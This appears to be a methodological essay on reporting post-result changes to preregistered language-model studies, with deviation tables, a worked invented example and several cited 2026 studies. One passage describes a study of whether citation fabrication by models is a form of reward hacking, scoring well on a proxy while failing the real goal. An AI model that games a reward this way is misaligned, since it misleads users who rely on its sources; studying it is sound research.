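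One study tested whether its saved states restored correctly. For each test state, five restored copies and one uninterrupted run followed the same scripted actions and had to finish identically. All 200 test states passed on one benchmark and all 20 on another. The second result is weaker evidence because so few states were tested, and a 95% confidence bound allows a true success rate as low as 83%. Restoration on that benchmark also left out the internal state of the program that ran the agent's code. If a team with saved states like these finds a fault in a prompt, it can correct the prompt and collect new responses from the original starting point, which rules out a changed environment as the reason for a different result.

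In the main experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value. A truthful note that gave the correct value raised the share of remaining items that the next model got right to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note. Falsifying the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the share to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Pakhomov and colleagues had fixed their main measure before collecting the data. It subtracts the effect of the falsified history from the effect of the note:

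(66 − 51) − (44 − 50) = 21 points

The published figure is 22, a difference that rounding can explain.

Freezing a measure's script does not guarantee that it will run. Suppose a registered script cannot read the files a study has collected. If the file format is the only problem, the team should write a small converter and leave the script unchanged. The script will still match its hash, and readers can compare a few records before and after conversion. If the script can't be made to work, two programmers can each write a replacement from the registered text, without seeing each other's code or the expected answer.

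If both replacements return 22 points, a slip in just one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Their agreement also suggests that the text is clear enough to follow. It doesn't prove that the original script would have given 22, because that script may contain choices the text leaves out. In this experiment, most states had three remaining items to score, but some had two. One program could calculate a share for each state and average the shares, while another could pool all the items, which gives less weight to states with two. Two programmers who both pooled the items would get the same result, but both might have departed from the plan. Even if the frozen script won't run, people can still read it to see which method it used.

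Agreement between two programs also doesn't show that the data they share are sound. Each continuation was limited to 24 steps. Models used all 24 in 80% of the runs with a falsified history but in only 60% of those with a truthful note, so Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may account for part of the difference. Two correct programs would return the same 22-point difference whether or not the limit contributed to it. They would also agree if both read the same mislabelled outputs, or if the same language model had written both and misread the plan the same way both times. Spending a few minutes running the replacements on planted data with a known answer would expose some of these shared errors.

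## How to report a post-result change

Readers can compare an old scorer with its replacement only if they know about the change. Evidence from psychology suggests that papers often omit such changes. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies against their preregistered plans. All were published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017 with preregistration badges. Twenty-five (93%) deviated from their plans, only one of those disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. Willroth and Atherton cite this work as finding that 89% of the 25 studies did not report all their deviations. The correct figure is 96% (24 of 25), because 89% is the share of all 27 studies.

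The undisclosed changes were most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12). Authors told Claesen and colleagues that some changes came from reviewers, that others were honest mistakes, and that some details had seemed too minor to mention. Some changes were minor, but the count weights all deviations equally. It doesn't include possible deviations where the plan was too vague to be sure, and it leaves out 11 plans that were too hard to identify or had too little detail to check. The sample is small and comes from a single journal, during a period when preregistration was new to psychology.

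Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for language-model studies. It can't be compiled from papers with long lists of amendments, because that would miss the studies that don't report their changes.

Journal editors seem to mind undisclosed deviations from a preregistration much more than disclosed ones. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors at psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average answer was 3.3, close to neutral, if the authors disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if they hadn't mentioned it and someone found it during peer review. The 34 were only a fifth of the editors invited (170), and they may care more about preregistration than the rest.

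The second question also assumes that someone finds the deviation, which may not happen often. The editors said they checked papers against their plans 65% of the time. But *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The paper also suggests that some authors don't report deviations because they haven't noticed them.

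Their software, RegCheck, is meant to make checking easier. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusion rules. The software finds the relevant passages in the registration and the paper, and a language model judges whether they are consistent. It quotes the passages so that the user can check the model's judgment. A team could run it on a draft before submitting. RegCheck would not have caught the fault in the invented team's script, because "partly agrees" would count as agreement in both the registration and the paper. To find that fault, someone has to compare the text with the code. Cummins and colleagues say the same general method can make that comparison too.

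### The fields of a deviation table

Willroth and Atherton propose a table with one row for each deviation. They advise against updating the registration once the results are known, so the table in the paper records any changes made after that point. The table's fields suit a language-model study with some additions.

| Field | What the authors enter | What a language-model study should add |
|---|---|---|
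| Type | The part of the study that changed, such as the sample size, the way a variable is computed or the inferential criteria | Whether the change is a correction or a change of standard |
| Reason | A typo or oversight, an error in data collection or documentation, unsuitable data, new knowledge, a reviewer's suggestion or a miscommunication | Evidence of the defect, such as a test on planted data |
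| Timing | One of five stages, from before data collection to after the results are known | Which outputs and results each person had seen |
| Original wording | The exact text of the registration | The hash of the old scorer |
| Description | What the authors did instead | The hash of the new scorer, the exact versions of the model and the judge, and whether the team ran either again |
| Reader impact | How the change affects the results and the risk of bias | The estimate and verdict with and without the change |

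A change of standard can be hard to spot in the type field. Willroth and Atherton's category for inferential criteria covers a new significance level, but they put a modified criterion for passing a manipulation check under inclusion and exclusion, so a lowered kappa threshold could end up among routine rules about outliers. Authors should therefore state that they changed a threshold. None of the listed reasons clearly covers a faulty scoring script. The closest is an error in data collection or documentation, and authors who choose it should add that the code contradicted the registered text.

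The five stages of timing are before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone opened the data, after someone opened the data but before the registered results were known, and after those results were known. These stages are too coarse for a study with validity checks, because a team may know its kappa before it knows its main result. *What Does a Harness Repair?* is more specific. In its first two studies, the authors saw only counts until every stage had run and they had committed the record of their final check. Before then, they had seen no accuracy figure, score or verdict from the main study.

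Such a statement should also cover what the team saw before registering. Before *Certifying Compressed Language Models* was registered, small trials had already compared two compressed models with their originals, and the results were known. The paper flags both pairs and leaves all 99 of their results out of its headline figures, including results on tests the trials had not used.

For the reader-impact field, a number is more useful than an assurance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, skipped a registered step for filling in missing capability scores and reports that the step would have filled in none, so a reader can see that skipping it made no difference. Gringras has a table with columns for the registered test, the test as run and the deviation. Its first row gives the result under the registered scoring, which a reader can use to reject the paper's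 verdict on H1.

The last part of Willroth and Atherton's table is for unregistered steps. Thomas and colleagues say that, beyond the usual items, a language-model registration should specify the prompts, the text-generation settings, the rules for reading an output and deciding whether it is valid, the eligible models, and the rate of invalid outputs at which the team will abandon a model. If the plan omits any of these, the team's choice belongs in the last part of the table.

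A team should also confirm that its change took effect. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of automatic transcription, added an audit to confirm that its experimental manipulation had physically occurred. After replacing a scorer, a team can similarly record the hash of the script that produced each published figure.

### What the author knew at each amendment

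*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports late changes unusually well. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A model that invents references might be doing this if its training rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 open models under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in total. One prompt asked for at least two citations and another asked only for a long answer. Under the registered plan, Naboulsi would attribute an increase in fabrication to the request for citations if that request raised fabrication by at least 5 percentage points more than the request for length did.

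The paper lists 14 amendments in a table whose last column gives the evidence that existed when Naboulsi recorded each one. Four of the amendments affect how a reader should interpret the results.

| No. | Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 June | Added a language-model judge to the pilot pipeline | A registered hand-check had failed |
| 10 | 15 June | Added a rule for the case where asking for length raised fabrication more | A pilot on another model had pointed that way, but no main result on the question existed |
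| 12 | 11 August | Rechecked citations that a database search had accepted as real | A blind hand-check of the main data, before the main analysis |
| 13 | 6 September | Disclosed that 12 of 23 registered models had run, and added three | The main analysis had already failed to support one hypothesis |

Naboulsi's software measured fabrication by looking up each citation in databases. After a hand-check failed in June, Naboulsi brought forward a judge model that could search the web. On a blind sample of 50 citations, the database search alone matched the human labels 46% of the time. Adding the judge raised this to 96%, above the registered standard of 90%. However, a program that labeled every citation real would have scored 88%, because most of the citations in the sample were real.

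To limit costs, Naboulsi then had the judge examine only the citations that the search had not confirmed. The plan was to amend this rule if more than 8% of the confirmed citations turned out to be wrong. The rate was 4.3% in the pilot, but a blind hand-check of 20 confirmed citations in the main data found that 8 were fabricated. Amendment 12 records this failure and the repair. For the repair, the judge examined 6,852 confirmed citations, all in answers whose label could still change, and classified 1,836 as fabricated.

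The repair more than doubled the estimate of one of the study's main effects. Before the recheck, asking for citations appeared to raise fabrication by 12.6 points more than asking for length did. After the recheck, the difference was 28.4 points. Both figures are well above 5 points, and Naboulsi reports both in the abstract.

Naboulsi recorded the repair before running the main analysis, so the p-values from that analysis could not have influenced the choice. The direction of the effect was easier to foresee, because Naboulsi had already calculated that 26.4% of answers to the prompt asking for citations could change label, compared with 14.6% for the prompt asking for length, and had predicted in the amendment that the old procedure would understate the difference. Saying that the repair came "before the confirmatory fit" is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds, and readers can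 tell only because the appendix gives these percentages. The 8% rule is a better defence because it required an amendment whichever way the repair would push the result.

Naboulsi calls the version without the recheck "registered", but that version includes the June amendments, which came after the original registration on 27 May. "As amended in June" would be clearer.

Amendment 13 came after the main analysis did not support Naboulsi's prediction that further training would raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works. Naboulsi then checked the analysis against the registered list and found that only 12 of the 23 models had run. The rest were cut because of computing costs, but nobody had recorded this as a deviation. With 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size, below its minimum of 80%.

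Before collecting more data, Naboulsi committed to adding three specific models from the registered list, keeping the analysis unchanged, and reporting the result whatever it was. Adding the models raised the chance of detection to 83%, and the hypothesis failed again. Naboulsi kept the 12-model analysis as the registered result and reported the 15-model analysis beside it.

Adding data after a null result gives a hypothesis a second chance to pass. Fixing the rule beforehand limited what Naboulsi could do with that chance, but nobody can know whether Naboulsi would also have looked at the list if the first result had been positive. The second analysis also failed, so the added data did not lead to a false finding. A reader who saw only the 15-model result would have had no reason to consider this.

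The last column is still mostly Naboulsi's own account, because only reviewers can ask for the original repository history with its dated commits. The public repository starts with a fresh history to keep the full set of questions out of future training data. The column is also useful when an amendment came too late. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) numbers its amendments and records what was known at each one. It reports that one amendment arrived together with the rebuilt test items it was supposed to govern, and that another came after the two pilot readings it covered. Most readers would otherwise assume that an amendment came before the step it describes.

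### A complete report for the invented study

The hypothetical team fixed its script after seeing a kappa of 0.63 and a 4-point rise. Its entry in the deviation table could read as follows, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Computation of a variable. Correction, with no change to any threshold. |
| Reason | Coding error. The script contradicted the registered text. |
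| Timing | After the results were known. |
| Seen by | The analyst had seen kappa, the 4-point rise and the 12 answers that only the human coder counted as agreement. The coder had seen the 100 coded answers but neither result. |
| Original wording | "Partly agrees" counts as agreement. |
| Description | The script counted "partly agrees" as disagreement. We changed one line and reran it on the stored labels for all 800 answers. |
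| Evidence of the defect | Given ten labels reading "partly agrees", the old script returns no agreements and the new one returns ten. |
| Scorer | Old script 3f9a…c1, new script b27e…08. |
| Models | Same dated versions of the model and the judge as in the manifest. We ran neither again. |
| Reader impact | Kappa rises from 0.63 to 0.88 and the difference from 4 to 7 points. The verdict changes from uninterpretable to supported. We looked for the fault because the validity check had failed. |

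If the team also discussed lowering its thresholds before it found the fault, it should say so and show the verdict under each combination of the two changes.

| | Registered thresholds: kappa 0.80, rise of 5 points | Lower thresholds: kappa 0.60, rise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original script: kappa 0.63, rise of 4 points | Uninterpretable | Supported |
| Repaired script: kappa 0.88, rise of 7 points | Supported | Supported |

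The left-hand column shows the effect of the repair alone, and the top row shows what the lower thresholds would have done without it. If a paper reported only the top left and bottom right cells, readers couldn't tell which change produced the new verdict. The table also shows that the lower thresholds gain the team nothing once it has repaired the script.

The abstract needs both verdicts, because many readers will see nothing else:

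> After we corrected a script that had miscounted "partly agrees", claiming expertise raised agreement with false claims by 7 percentage points, which supports our registered hypothesis. With the original script, the rise was 4 points and a failed validity check made the study uninterpretable.

The limitations section should deal with how the team came to find the fault:

> We found the scoring error after seeing that the validity check had failed and that the rise was below our threshold, and we might not have found it if both had passed.

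The results section should add the interval for the corrected rise, roughly 3 to 11 points. Without it, readers could take "supported" to mean that the data rule out a rise below 5 points.

### Which verdict should lead

A report should give the corrected verdict first when anyone can confirm the defect and the plan permits only one repair. In the invented study, opening with "uninterpretable" would give more prominence to a verdict produced by a coding error. The same order applies when a correction removes a finding, so Kwon's file-by-file analysis should come before the p-values calculated as if repeated runs were independent.

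If the correction is debatable, the paper should report the registered result first. Sometimes the dispute is over whether there was a defect at all, as with the empty outputs in Gringras's paper. That paper should open with the registered result, that five of six models passed, and then give the alternative scoring.

In other cases, it is clear what the defect is but not how to repair it. Suppose the invented team's judge could not recognise partial agreement, and four replacement judges all pass the kappa check but give rises of 3, 5, 6 and 8 points. The team should open the abstract by stating that the study was uninterpretable with its registered judge, then give the range from 3 to 8 points. Choosing the judge that gave 6 because it is near the middle would still mean choosing after seeing the results. If all four had given at least 5 points, the team could add that every replacement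 it tried supported the hypothesis.

Naboulsi had an easier decision, because the recheck didn't change the verdict and only the size of the effect was in doubt. The abstract puts the larger figure first, but starting with 12.6 would have been safer. The larger figure depends on a judge's labels, and in a hand-checked sample, only 48 of the 60 citations the judge labeled fabricated were in fact fabricated.

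If only the threshold changed after the results, the study's verdict is still the one reached under the registered threshold. Any argument for a lower threshold can go in the discussion. The phrase "supported under a revised criterion" doesn't belong in the abstract, because readers will remember "supported" and forget the qualification.

### Corrections after publication

A team may find the fault only after its paper is out. Other people may by then have cited the old number, so correcting the file quietly would leave them with a figure they can no longer find. The team should publish a new version, keep the old one available and put a dated notice at the top. If the invented team had published its original result, the notice might read:

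> Version 2, 14 March 2027. Version 1 reported a rise of 4 points and a failed validity check. The scoring script had counted "partly agrees" as disagreement, contrary to our registration. We have corrected the script, and the rise is now 7 points, kappa is 0.88 and the results support the hypothesis. We have not changed the thresholds. We have also corrected the agreement rates in both conditions and the comparison of medical and historical questions.

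The notice repeats the old figure so that a reader who has seen it elsewhere can tell that it has been replaced. This would have helped readers of the compression audit, whose published count of 4 claims later became 1 of 11. Naboulsi does this for a less important figure. An earlier draft said 6,784 citations were due for rechecking, and the paper explains that this was a planning figure from before the judge had finished and that the final count is 6,852. Naboulsi also replaced 45 legal questions that broke the study's date limit. The replacement came before any model had answered them, and Naboulsi kept the original file and its hash alongside the new ones.

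Finding every claim that depended on the old number usually takes longer than changing the number itself. In the invented study, those claims include the agreement rate in each condition, any comparison between topics and the sample size planned for a follow-up. Such claims may also appear outside the paper, in a dataset description or on the front page of a code repository. The team should search all of these for the old figure and list in the notice what it changed.

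Some dependent claims are easy to miss because they contain no number. With 12 models, Naboulsi found that asking for citations lowered fabrication in base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, and raised it in the others. One of the three models added later was a base model in which fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi reports this exception in the abstract and results, and says that the paper no longer makes the general claim. But the introduction's list of contributions still includes the unqualified claim that asking for citations moves fabrication in opposite directions in the two groups.

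*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how audits of AI benchmarks go wrong, shows that dropping a validity check can affect both a metric's name and the claims made about it. The study's plan included a human check that a new metric measured the intended concept. The authors dropped the check and, under a fallback they had registered, renamed the metric from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio". Keeping the old name would have implied something that nobody had tested. They also retracted the language of construct validity from every claim that would have needed the check.

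Corrections need checking too. A second AI model repeatedly reviewed the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* and often refused to approve the reports. Most of the later refusals were over a repair made to satisfy the previous review. A team that has just found an error is likely to be in a hurry, so someone other than the person who wrote the fix should compare the old and new versions before the notice goes out.

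### Putting the important change first

Willroth and Atherton advise authors to report too many deviations rather than too few, and several of the studies from 2026 list between 14 and 20 changes. But few readers will study the twelfth row of a table as carefully as the first, so an author could bury an awkward change among harmless ones and still claim to have disclosed everything.

Naboulsi's table lists amendments by date, so the one that more than doubled a main effect comes twelfth, after entries about the format of identification codes and the route requests took to a provider. Naboulsi partly makes up for this by naming amendments 10, 12 and 13 above the table as the ones to scrutinise.

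Authors can list the changes by their effect on the verdict rather than by date. Changes that reversed a verdict come first, followed by those whose effect nobody can determine, those that moved an estimate without changing a verdict, and those that changed no result. Each entry keeps its date and original number so readers can still reconstruct the sequence. The first group belongs in the main text, and the rest can go in an appendix. Authors can also label individual claims, as *Same Facts, Different Remedy* does, to show which results a late change affected.

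Ordering changes by effect also discourages readers from judging a study by how many changes it discloses. Fifteen harmless changes are less worrying than a single moved threshold. One study that Claesen and colleagues examined reported recruiting 81 children instead of 80, which counts as one deviation, just as replacing the main statistical test would.

Authors have to work out the effects of a change, and they may do so only after making it. The cut from 23 models to 12 first appeared in Naboulsi's amendment 11, which added the 12 models to a table of codes and looked purely clerical. Nobody noticed for almost three months that the study had lost much of its statistical power. Authors should therefore compare the finished study with the original registration as well as reviewing each amendment.

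The first line of any deviation log should give the verdict with every change undone, or say why the team can't calculate it. Undoing each change separately isn't enough. GPT-5.2 fails only when both of Gringras's changes to the test of H1 are undone, so a log that undid them one at a time would list both as harmless.
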